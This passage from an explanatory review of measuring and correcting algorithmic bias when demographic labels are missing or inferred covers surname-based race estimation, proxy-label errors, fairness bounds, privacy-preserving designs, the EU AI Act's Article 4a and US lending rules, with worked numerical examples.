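| 2 | 2.6% | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 0.231 | 0.226 |
| 6 | 66.4% | 0.223 | 0.196 |

The model's scores are close to those in the third column, so most of the difference between clusters reflects how common malignant lesions are in each. The difference does not show that the model treats patients in cluster 4 worse than those in cluster 2.

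The AUC is better evidence of unequal performance because it does not depend directly on how common the disease is. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the six clusters that contained malignant lesions. In the worst cluster, the model was not much better than random guessing at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones. Part of this spread may be due to chance, since the test set had only about 1,000 images. But the gap of 0.21 is about twice the average gap between demographic groups under ordinary training. A hospital that checked its results only by sex and age could miss it.

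The best argument for learned groups is that they can reveal failures that demographic categories hide. A patient whose cancer a model misses because the lesion looks unusual is harmed whatever their sex or race, and the problem may not match any demographic category. Demographic categories can also be too coarse, since a model may work well for women on average but fail those with one kind of lesion. Clustering can help developers find such images so that specialists can examine them or collect more.

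Learned groups cannot necessarily replace recorded ones. People care about race and sex partly because of past and present discrimination, and a cluster of similar images has no such history. If the clusters mix patients of different races, the hospital cannot tell from good results in every cluster whether its model misses more cancers in Black patients. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs are difficult to evaluate in a real application without demographic data. The improvements for demographic groups reported above were all measured with group labels, even for models trained without them.

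## Can inferred or incomplete group labels do the job?

Many organisations lack a correct group label for each person but can guess people's groups from proxies, survey some people, or consult a census of a similar population. How far such data can replace complete labels depends on how often the labels are wrong or missing, and on whether the errors are related to the decisions being examined.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

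A common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census data on the racial make-up of people with each surname and on where members of each racial group live. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(place | race).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so that the probabilities for all races add up to 1. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 10,000 of its White residents. The odds that a resident with this surname is Black are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

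*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US consumer finance regulator used BISG to look for racial discrimination in car loans, because lenders generally cannot ask applicants their race. The method supported a $98 million fine against one lender. It was also controversial, partly because other researchers found that it tended to overstate disparities.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) gives two more recent examples. Meta uses a version of BISG to check which groups see its advertisements, as part of a settlement over housing discrimination. Researchers have also used it to study whether the US tax authority, which does not record race, audits some groups more often. In the paper's own data on voters in six southern states, surname geocoding had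 an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90.

### How wrong labels distort a gap

Suppose the hospital in the screening example guesses its patients' groups and mislabels 20% of each group at random. On average, it would find the following among the 200 sick patients.

| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients who belong to group A | 128 | 32 |
| Sick patients who belong to group B | 8 | 32 |
| Flagged by the model | 107.2 of 136 | 44.8 of 64 |
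| Apparent sensitivity | 79% | 70% |

The true gap of 20 percentage points appears as about 9. Group A is four times as large as group B, so half of the sick patients labelled B actually belong to group A. Random errors like these hide unfairness, but the hospital could correct for them if it knew the error rates. Members of group B make up 50% of the sick patients labelled B and 6% of those labelled A. Dividing the apparent gap by the difference, 0.44, recovers the true gap of 20 points. To learn the error rates, the hospital would need correct labels for a sample of patients.

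Guessing people's group from proxies often produces non-random errors, which can inflate the measured gap between groups. Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The high-income one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income one has the reverse. An auditor who guesses race from neighbourhood assigns everyone in the high-income one to group A and everyone in the low-income one to group B.

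Under one lending policy, the bank approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, but the auditor finds 100% and 0%, because the audit counts approved members of group B as group A and rejected members of group A as group B.

Under another policy, the bank favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the low-income one.

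| Lending policy | True gap | Gap from assigning each person to a group | Gap from weighting by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve by income only | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favour group B at each income | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |

The last column uses a method that Chen and colleagues propose. Each applicant counts towards both groups, in proportion to the probability of belonging to each:

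approval rate for group g = Σ P(g | proxies) · decision / Σ P(g | proxies),

where the decision is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. With accurate probabilities and enough data, this gives the right answer if people with the same proxies have the same chance of approval whatever their group. The first policy meets this condition. The second does not, because members of group B do better than their neighbours from group A, and the method therefore overstates the disadvantage of group B. If they did worse than their neighbours, it would understate it.

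A group-blind model meets the condition automatically if the probabilities take account of everything the model receives, because people with the same proxies then have the same inputs and get the same decision. This helps an organisation check its own model for demographic parity. It helps less with sensitivity, which requires the probabilities to be accurate among sick patients in particular. If an illness is more common in one group, census figures will give the wrong probabilities for people who have it.

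Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. They guessed race from the make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small statistical area. Assigning each person to a group overstated the gap in approvals between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants were approved less often in tracts where their own group predominated than elsewhere.

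Using only confident guesses made the overstatement worse. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants excluded from 6.5% to 63%, and those who remained were less typical of their groups. Weighting by probability understated the gaps instead, because White applicants did better than Black and Hispanic applicants from the same tracts.

### Decisions in one dataset, groups in another

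Sometimes no single dataset contains both the groups people belong to and the decisions made about them. For example, a bank may know how many applicants it approved in each neighbourhood, while a census gives the share of each group living there.

| | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 70 | 30 |
| Applicants from group B | 30 | 70 |
| Approved applicants | 57 | 48 |

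The 57 approvals in neighbourhood 1 could include all 30 applicants from group B or none of them. If they include none, and the 48 approvals in neighbourhood 2 include all 30 applicants from group A, the approval rates are 87% for group A and 18% for group B. In the opposite case, the rates are 27% and 78%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 69 points in favour of group A to 51 points in favour of group B. More applicants would not narrow this range, because it does not come from chance.

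*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) works out such bounds for gaps in positive decisions, true-positive rates and true-negative rates. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) summarises the result as showing that a reliable estimate is infeasible unless the proxies are highly informative about the decision or the group. For example, if every neighbourhood contained only one group, each applicant's group could be identified from the census, and the range would shrink to a single value.

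In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) compute a range for the gap by calculating it for each possible population that fits both datasets. In their example, a bank records savings and occupation, and a census records occupation and ethnicity. The true gap lay within the range in all 25,000 simulated cases, although the two datasets did not quite match in most of them.

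Ramineni and colleagues also suggest using the average over all these populations as an estimate. This estimate was only 0.2 percentage points too low on average, but individual errors had a spread of about 15 points, so it could be far off for any one model. The small average error is weak evidence of accuracy, because nothing in the simulations' design favoured either group, and errors in opposite directions would cancel out. The simulations also used only three yes-or-no variables, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

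### Adding a small labelled sample

A sample of people whose group and outcome are both known can narrow the range considerably. Elzayn and colleagues combine such a sample with probabilities of group membership for everyone else. They calculate the gap between groups in two ways and show when the true gap must lie between the two results.

One calculation weights people by their probability of belonging to each group, as Chen and colleagues do. The other fits a straight line to the relation between the probability of belonging to a group and the outcome, then takes the difference between the line's values at probabilities 1 and 0. In the bank's two neighbourhoods, the approval rate rises by 9 points, from 48% to 57%, as the probability of belonging to group A rises from 30% to 70%. The weighted gap is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 points, and the straight line gives 9 / 0.4 = 22.5 points. If the bank in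 fact approved 60% of group A and 50% of group B in neighbourhood 1, and 55% and 45% in neighbourhood 2, the true gap is 12 points, between the two estimates.

This works if two quantities have the same sign:

E[Cov(outcome, group | probability)] and E[Cov(outcome, probability | group)].

Here both are positive. Among people with the same probability of belonging to group A, members of the group do better, and within each group, people with a higher probability do better. In Chen and colleagues' second policy the signs differ, and both calculations overstate the true gap of 10 points, giving 18.4 and an impossible 115. The signs can be determined from the labelled sample but not from the probabilities alone.

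Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted whether people would vote. In each of the six states, they used data on 150,000 people, including the self-reported race of only 1,500. The range always contained the true gap, within its statistical margin of error, and nearly always showed which group had the higher rate. On average, it was 3.8 times narrower than the range from Kallus, Mao and Zhou's method, which consistently ran from 50 points in one direction to 50 in the other.

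The comparison favours the newer method, which uses labelled people, while the older one does not need them. A random sample of 1,500 labelled people would also allow a direct estimate. If 300 of them were Black and the model predicted that about 60% of each group would vote, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The probabilities are therefore most useful when the labelled sample is too small to give a precise enough direct estimate.

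### What an audit should disclose

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether missing group labels change which correction method an audit recommends. The experiment compared five candidate methods, including ordinary training, reweighing and group-specific thresholds, on four prediction tasks based on US census surveys. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the group labels from the correction methods.

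The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases when some labels were missing, but it changed in 53.8% when Tomar reran the audit with all the labels and a different random seed. The first figure is therefore weak evidence that missing labels make audits unreliable. With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, but some of these changes were only in name, because in that case reweighing and one other method produce exactly the same model as ordinary training. Counting identical models once lowered the figure to 43.7%.

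Tomar concludes that an audit should disclose nine things.

| Question | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | All candidate methods; the rule for choosing between them; any candidates with identical predictions |
| How much is the comparison worth? | How often the result changes in a rerun with all labels; how many people have labels; whether some groups lack labels more often |
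| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex; worst-group performance beside overall performance; which group is worst served, and how often that changes between runs |

The worst-group figures make levelling down easier to detect. In Tomar's experiment, choosing thresholds for equalized odds reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and in the worst-served combination of race and sex.

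The rerun is an imperfect baseline, as Tomar acknowledges, because it also drew a new sample of people. The experiment kept the true labels for evaluating the models and choosing between them, so it shows how missing labels affect corrections but doesn't capture the measurement errors that Chen and colleagues found. An audit based on guessed labels would also need to report how the labels were guessed and what range of gaps is compatible with the data, neither of which is among the nine items.

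### Correcting a model with guessed groups

Guesses too inaccurate to measure a gap precisely may still help to reduce it, since a correction only has to push the model in the right direction. Elzayn and colleagues adapted their measurement method for training. The adapted method minimises prediction error while keeping the straight-line estimate of the gap below a chosen limit, and it uses the labelled sample to ensure that this estimate is at least as large as the true gap.

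They tested it on voters in Florida, where an uncorrected model had gaps between Black and other voters of 21 to 29 points, depending on the measure. With labels for 1% of people, the new method met the target on average in all 12 combinations of fairness measure and limit. Training with only the labelled people never met the target, and two earlier methods met it only once in total. The new method's accuracy varied, but was often similar to or slightly better than that of the other methods.

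Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, use only the guesses that are likely to be right. They train a neural network to predict the sensitive attribute, using the 20% of people who have labels. The network then makes several predictions for each remaining person, with different parts of it switched off at random each time. The more these predictions vary, the less certain the guess. They train the final model only on people whose guesses are sufficiently certain, under the fairness constraints of Agarwal and colleagues.

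On the census income data, where 85% of the guesses were right, using only the confident guesses made almost no difference. The gap in positive decisions fell from 17.1 percentage points to below 1 with true labels, all guesses or confident guesses, and accuracy was about 83% in each case. On the COMPAS data on reoffending, where only 72% of the guesses were right, the three sets of labels gave different results.

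| Labels used for the correction (COMPAS) | Accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 68.1% | 28.5 points | 32.5 points |
| True labels | 63.4% | 3.2 points | 4.1 points |
| All guesses | 63.4% | 4.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Confident guesses only | 67.6% | 8.5 points | 7.4 points |
| All guesses, weighted by confidence | 67.2% | 2.7 points | 8.3 points |

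Kenfack and colleagues emphasise that their approach can do better than training with the true labels. On COMPAS, its accuracy was about four points higher, but its equalized odds gap was nearly twice as large, so the choice depends on whether accuracy or equalized odds matters more.

They justify the selection by arguing that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose group is difficult to infer. This holds for demographic parity, since a model whose inputs contain no information about the group must flag both groups equally often. It does not extend to sensitivity, because an illness may look different in sick members of group B even if the inputs don't reveal who belongs to that group. The model could then miss more of these patients, and the correction would leave them out even though they need it.

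Other methods infer the groups without group labels for anyone. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) assume that certain features, such as age and marital status, follow a different pattern in each group. A statistical procedure finds these patterns and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each inferred group. The method then removes the part of the features that these probabilities can predict, and penalises any remaining link between the probabilities and the model's output.

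The guesses were weak. Their AUC, which would be 0.5 by chance, was 0.70 for sex in the income data, 0.62 for race in COMPAS, and 0.57 for sex in a set of 452 heart records. The equalized odds gap still fell from 4.6 to 2.5 points on the income data and from 24.2 to 13.0 on COMPAS, while accuracy fell by 1.9 and 0.3 points. Lin and Booth caution that they measure fairness relative to the estimated attribute, so the true groups may receive less protection.

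*Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation* (Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) uses two clusters of similar people as stand-ins for men and women, and reports results comparable to those with true labels. It tests this only on the income data, in which sex is unusually easy to infer from the other features. Neither method ensures that the patterns it finds correspond to the attribute of concern, and the learned groups in the previous section have the same problem.

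### Labels missing more often in one group

People who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race or sex. If 40% of group A and 80% of group B in the screening example decline to answer, the hospital has labels for 480 patients in group A and 40 in group B. Group B then appears to be about 8% of patients instead of 20%.

If patients' willingness to answer depends only on their group, measured sensitivity will still be right on average. But the hospital will have labels for only about eight sick patients in group B, and the margin of error will rise from 15 points to about 34. If the patients the model serves worst are the least willing to answer, the hospital will also underestimate the gap.

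*Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for the simpler case. A single neural network predicts the outcome and estimates both the probabilities of the missing group labels and how often each group withholds them. To calculate the fairness penalty, the method draws 100 possible sets of labels from those probabilities and averages the resulting fairness gaps, so a label with a 55% probability is not treated as certain.

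When the decisions and the guesses about who is a woman are learned together, training could reduce the measured gap by changing the guesses without changing any decision. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by keeping the fairness penalty from influencing the guesses.

They tested the method on photographs of celebrities and on the census income data, after hiding a quarter of the outcomes and many of the group labels. At similar accuracy, it generally left smaller gaps than rival methods that also lacked the true labels, and it needed no group labels for new people. Its estimates of how often each group's labels were missing varied in accuracy. For sex in the income data, it estimated 43% and 86% when the true rates were 40% and 80%, but 32% and 35% when they were 20% and 40%, so the second pair of estimates barely reflected that one group withheld labels twice as often as the other.

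### Guessing without consent

Guessing a person's race may be worse than asking. A person can decline to answer, but guessing takes away that choice, often without the person's knowledge. A guess based on a surname may be wrong, for example if the person took a spouse's name, and the organisation may later use the guess for another purpose. Fabris and colleagues acknowledge that having others assign people to groups can be harmful in itself and that guessing from proxies may reinforce stereotypes. They prefer self-reported labels.

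Their answer for cases without such labels is that measuring a gap requires only the number of people from each group who received each decision. Methods known as quantification estimate these numbers directly. Suppose the hospital has a tool that mislabels 20% of each group, and it labels about 70.4 of the 232 flagged patients as group B. If x of the flagged patients really belong to group B, then

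0.8x + 0.2(232 − x) = 70.4,

so x = 40. The same calculation gives 160 for the unflagged patients. The model therefore flags 40 of the 200 patients in group B, or 20%, which is correct even though half of the patients the tool labels B belong to group A. The hospital can discard the individual labels, and they would be of little use to anyone who obtained them.

This simple version requires the tool's error rates to be the same among flagged and unflagged patients. Fabris and colleagues tested six quantification methods under five kinds of difficulty, including changes in the population. They found that such methods measured demographic parity better than either approach that Chen and colleagues compared. Two of the methods estimated the gap precisely but were poor at identifying any individual's group.

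Quantification reduces the harm to individuals but does not remove every objection. Some people still have to provide their labels to train the tool, and the organisation still analyses everyone's data for signs of race or sex. A hospital also cannot use group totals to decide which threshold to apply to a particular patient.

Kenfack and colleagues offer a correction for developers who worry about the ethics of guessing people's groups. The developer trains an ordinary model, with no fairness constraint, on only those people whose group is hard to guess. This lowered the gap in positive decisions from 17.1 to 10.6 points on the income data, but only from 28.5 to 27.2 on COMPAS. To find these people, the developer still has to try to guess everyone's group first.

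## What are the ethical and legal limits on collecting sensitive attributes?

Organisations can ask people which groups they belong to instead of guessing. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who work on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Some had no access to personal data, while others worked in fields where the law requires companies to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. Many lacked the data they felt they needed to detect bias, but Andrus and colleagues do not recommend that companies simply collect more. They regard whether and how companies should collect such data as an open question.

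### The case for asking

Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) argue in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination in data-driven decision models* that privacy rules and anti-discrimination rules pull in opposite directions. Their argument rests on ordinary regression. Suppose an employer has paid everyone €20,000 a year plus €1,000 for each year of education, but has paid members of group B €5,000 less. The groups are equally large. Members of group A have 14 years of education on average and members of group B have 10, with a standard deviation of two years in each group. Write x for years of education and G for the group, with G = 1 for group B and 0 for group A. A regression that leaves out the group gives each year of education a value of

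1,000 − 5,000 · Cov(x, G) / Var(x) = 1,000 − 5,000 · (−1/8) = 1,625.

The model gives education too much weight because education is partly a proxy for group membership. It predicts an average pay gap of 4 × €1,625 = €6,500, but education accounts for only €4,000 of that. The other €2,500 is half of the €5,000 penalty, which therefore remains in the predictions.

A regression that includes the group recovers the true figures of €1,000 and −€5,000. The employer can then drop the group term and use a model that needs only education. Žliobaitė and Custers conclude that developers need the attribute to build a fair model but not to run it. Their remedy assumes that the data contain everything else that properly affects pay. If members of group B also had less relevant experience and nobody recorded it, the group term would include the effect of that difference, and dropping the term would overcorrect.

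### Four objections and their replies

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes the risks that collecting sensitive attributes poses to the people who provide them and to the groups those people belong to.

The most familiar risks of collecting sensitive attributes are breach and misuse. Nobody can take back a leaked record of a person's religion or sexual orientation, and some people could lose their jobs or be put in danger as a result. An organisation can also use the data for a purpose that people never agreed to. Dutch municipal registers recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative reasons before the German occupation began in 1940, and the occupiers used them to find Jewish residents.

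A list of confirmed labels is much easier to misuse than a set of guesses, so collecting labels adds risk even though other data often reveal people's groups. Collecting fewer labels reduces that risk. In the screening example, the hospital could measure sensitivity for group B to within about 15 percentage points with 40 sick patients from that group, but it would need about 370 to measure it to within 5 points. If it asked all its patients for their group, it would have to ask about 9,200 people, because group B makes up a fifth of patients and only a fifth of those are sick. If it waited for the diagnoses and asked only the sick patients, it would have to ask about 1,850.

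Collecting sensitive attributes can expose whole groups to surveillance. The hospital needs about 370 sick patients from each group for this precision, whatever the group's size, so it may have to ask nearly every sick member of a small minority but only a small share of those in the majority. In 2019, the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had sought out homeless Black people in Atlanta to scan their faces, so that a face-recognition system would work better on dark skin. The people who supply the data may not benefit from greater accuracy, for example if the police use face recognition to watch their neighbourhood.

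Asking people for consent and giving them a say in how their data are used can answer part of this objection. Andrus and Villeneuve worry that groups may lose the power to define unfair treatment for themselves. If members of a group do not want a system at all, measuring its accuracy for them does not address their complaint.

Categories can also misdescribe people. US federal standards long counted people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White, so statistics that followed those standards could not reveal gaps affecting this group. Broad categories can hide differences between people within them. A column headed "race" may also encourage people to attribute a gap to biology when it is caused by how institutions treat people.

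Organisations can reduce these errors by letting people describe themselves, accepting more than one answer, and recording who assigned each label. They can also choose the attribute that fits the suspected problem, such as skin tone for photographs of skin disease. A race label can record how society classifies people, which is often what matters when the concern is discrimination, so using race to measure gaps between groups does not require believing that race is biological. Putting race into a clinical formula, which a later section covers, is harder to defend on these grounds.

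The last objection is that measurement may lead to no remedy. A company may collect the data, publish a figure and change nothing, so people have taken the risk for no benefit. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, measuring the disparity did lead researchers and the manufacturer to develop a repair, which reduced it by 84%. But measurement doesn't guarantee a repair, so an organisation could commit itself before collecting the data to what it will do if it finds a gap of a given size. If it can't name anything it would do, this objection is a good reason not to collect the data, whereas the other three mostly concern how to collect it.

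### Keeping the labels from the organisation

An organisation can sometimes obtain the results it needs without seeing anyone's label. Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, propose that a trusted third party hold the sensitive attributes. In the screening example, this could work as follows:

1. Patients give their group labels to the third party, which stores them under code numbers.
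2. The hospital sends the third party a list of code numbers, with each patient's true condition and whether the model flagged them.
3. The third party matches the two lists and calculates the sensitivity in each group.
4. It sends back only the two percentages.

The hospital learns about the gap but not which group any patient belongs to. However, the third party now holds both the labels and information about illness, which makes it a target for theft. The hospital could also still work out a patient's label by requesting the figures twice, leaving that patient out the second time, and comparing the results. To prevent this, the third party can refuse a request if it covers almost the same patients as an earlier one, or add a little random noise to its answers.

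Correcting the model is harder than measuring the gap because some corrections reveal patients' groups. In the reweighing example, patients recorded as sick received a weight of 0.9 in group A and 1.8 in group B. A hospital that received these weights could infer everyone's group. To prevent this, the third party would have to train the model itself or use a method that needs only group averages, such as the size of the gap after each round of training. Group-specific thresholds raise the same problem at deployment, because the decision reveals a patient's group whenever their score falls between the two thresholds.

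*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to use sensitive attributes without trusting any single organisation with them. It uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. A simple form splits each label into two random-looking numbers. Suppose the label is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. A patient in group B might send 417 to the hospital and 584 to a regulator. These add up to 1,001, and the last three digits, 001, give the label. A patient in group A might send 417 and 583, which add up to 1,000. Neither number reveals the label by itself, because each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999.

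To count the sick patients in group B whom the model flagged, the hospital tells the regulator which patients were both sick and flagged. The hospital and the regulator then each add up their own numbers for those patients. If the hospital's total ends in 310 and the regulator's ends in 714, the sum ends in 024, so 24 of those patients are in group B. The same count over all sick patients gives 40 in group B, so the model's sensitivity for that group is 24/40, or 60%.

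Kilbertus and colleagues use this kind of calculation to let a regulator check whether a model is fair, a company train a model under a fairness constraint, and a person verify that a decision came from the model the regulator checked. Training requires the parties to multiply hidden numbers as well as add them, which takes far more communication. The protection fails if the company and the regulator pool their numbers.

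Both designs reduce the risk of breaches and misuse, but neither addresses badly chosen categories or organisations that measure a gap and ignore it.

### The EU's exception for correcting bias

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. This category covers data about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions and trade union membership, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. It does not include sex or age. A bank or hospital that compares results for men and women still needs a lawful basis for using their data, but it does not need an Article 9 exception to use the record of each person's sex.

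Inferring sensitive attributes instead of asking for them does not avoid the prohibition. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations to appear online with their partners' names. It ruled that data count as special category data if they allow someone to deduce a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a list of ethnic origins inferred from surnames probably needs an exception too.

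Article 9 contains several exceptions. People can give explicit consent, and hospitals can process health data to provide care. Another exception covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally used this exception to let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. Providers are organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market; organisations that use one are called deployers. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and medicine.

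*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act and inserted a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. *Article 4a* allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, provided they meet six conditions and comply with the GDPR.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No adequate substitute | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively |
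| Limits on re-use | Technical limits on re-using the data, and up-to-date security and privacy measures, including replacing names with codes |
| Controlled access | Only authorised people, bound by confidentiality, may see the data, and the organisation documents their access |
| No sharing | Other parties may not receive or access the data |
| Deletion | The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first |
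| Written reasons | Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do |

The substitute test depends on technical questions covered in earlier sections. Synthetic patients are unlikely to show how often a model misses real illness in group B, because their records only reproduce what the developer already knew about the group. A public collection of anonymised X-rays with patients' ethnicity might be enough for a first check of the model, but not for checking it on the hospital's own patients. If a correction method needs labels for only 1,000 people, a developer will struggle to show that labels for 100,000 are strictly necessary.

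The ban on sharing is hard to reconcile with Veale and Binns's proposal. A hospital that sent patients' ethnicity to an independent third party would seem to break the ban. If patients gave this information directly to the third party, the third party would probably need its own legal basis, since Article 4a covers only providers and deployers. It is also unclear whether one of Kilbertus and colleagues' random-looking numbers counts as special category data when neither holder can work out the sensitive attribute from their own number alone.

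Unlike the provision it replaced, Article 4a can also be used by deployers of high-risk systems and by providers and deployers of any other AI system or model. Their processing must be strictly necessary in view of biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. A hospital can therefore test a model it bought for bias without relying on the manufacturer. But this part of the article "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. Only providers of high-risk systems have that duty, under another part of the Act.

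### Deletion and models that need the attribute

The deletion rule suits corrections that use group labels only in training. A developer can reweight the data or train under a constraint, check the result, and then delete the labels.

Group-specific thresholds are different because the hospital needs a label for every new patient. The more natural reading of Article 4a is that it covers the work of finding and correcting a bias, and that a hospital needs another legal basis, possibly explicit consent or the provision of care, to use ethnicity in everyday decisions. One could argue instead that each decision corrects the bias afresh, so the hospital could use each patient's label and then delete it. But the hospital would then be using special category data routinely and indefinitely under a provision meant for exceptional cases. It would also have to explain why a correction that does not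 need the label at deployment would not be good enough. Thresholds that depend on sex or age do not raise this problem under Article 9.

Deletion also makes monitoring harder. A gap may reopen when the model is used on different patients, and a hospital that has deleted its labels must collect them again to find out. Outside researchers also can't repeat the calculation to check the original result. Keeping the percentages and the number of people in each group would preserve some of the evidence, if the groups are large enough not to identify anyone.

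A hospital may already hold a patient's ethnicity for other lawful purposes. On the most natural reading, the deletion rule covers the data the hospital processes for bias correction, such as a copy made for the test, rather than the patient's medical record. Hospitals could then repeat tests more easily than banks, if their records are good enough.

### Support and criticism

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supports, in principle, the wider exception in the Commission's draft. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. They reasoned that processing sensitive data creates risks for the people in the dataset, but that uncorrected bias may put more people at risk once a system is in use.

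The draft required only that the processing be "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others. The EDPB and EDPS asked for a test of strict necessity for both, and the final text includes it. They also wanted to limit the exception for systems that are not high-risk to cases where the possible harm is sufficiently serious. The final text lists the kinds of harm that qualify but sets no threshold for how serious the harm must be.

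*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, criticises the exception itself. It argues that Article 4a will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also considers replacing names with codes a weak safeguard, because AI tools can increasingly identify the people in a detailed dataset. Finally, it warns that regulators may find it hard to tell whether developers of systems that are not high-risk misuse the data, because those systems escape most of the AI Act's requirements.

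The criticism of codes is sound, but codes are only one of the required safeguards. The oversight gap is more serious. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data-protection authorities can investigate any organisation that relies on Article 4a, but an authority sees the organisation's written reasons only if it asks for them. However, EDRi's discussion of the article does not explain how a deployer could find a gap between ethnic groups without data on ethnicity. Refusing the exception would protect people from misuse of their data but leave some discrimination undetected.

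### When the EU rules apply to medical devices

The permission in Article 4a took effect well before the duty to look for bias. The European Union placed the article in a part of the AI Act that already applies, so that providers could start testing early. The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 4a is in force |
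| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act requirements can give way to equivalent product rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements begin for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

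The subgroup monitoring and documentation that AuntMinnieEurope described in August 2026 will therefore not be compulsory under the AI Act for medical devices until August 2028 at the earliest. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a screening system before then can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case. The Commission may also limit the requirements on data and bias for medical devices if it finds that the EU's medical-device rules already give equivalent protection.

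### Lending in the United States

The EU restricts what organisations may do with sensitive data, while US lending law often forbids lenders from asking for it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the detailed rules. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may ask for any information unless an exception applies. The exceptions include race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, which a lender may ask about only in certain circumstances (CFPB, 2017).

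Mortgages are the main exception. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* explains that lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must generally collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. This is why Chen and colleagues could study 17 million mortgage applications with self-reported race, while the regulator had to guess the race of people with car loans. The law requires lenders to collect this data for mortgages but bans them from collecting it for car loans, although the reasons to worry about discrimination are similar.

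A lender may also ask to carry out a self-test, a study designed to check its own compliance with the Act. It must tell applicants that they need not answer. Regulators and applicants generally cannot obtain the results for use against the lender, but this privilege applies only if the lender is taking appropriate action to correct any likely violation. This requirement partly answers the objection that measurement leads to no remedy.

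According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a lender that has data on applicants' race or sex still may not consider it "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. This appears to rule out group-specific thresholds for loans. The dispute between Kroll, Bent and others described earlier is partly about whether the rule also prohibits a correction that uses race only in training.

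US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, as the National Law Review explains, occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately affects one group, even without apparent intent to discriminate. A lender can defend such a policy by showing a legitimate business need for it. The ban on disparate treatment makes it risky to use protected characteristics, while liability for disparate impact gives organisations a reason to measure them.

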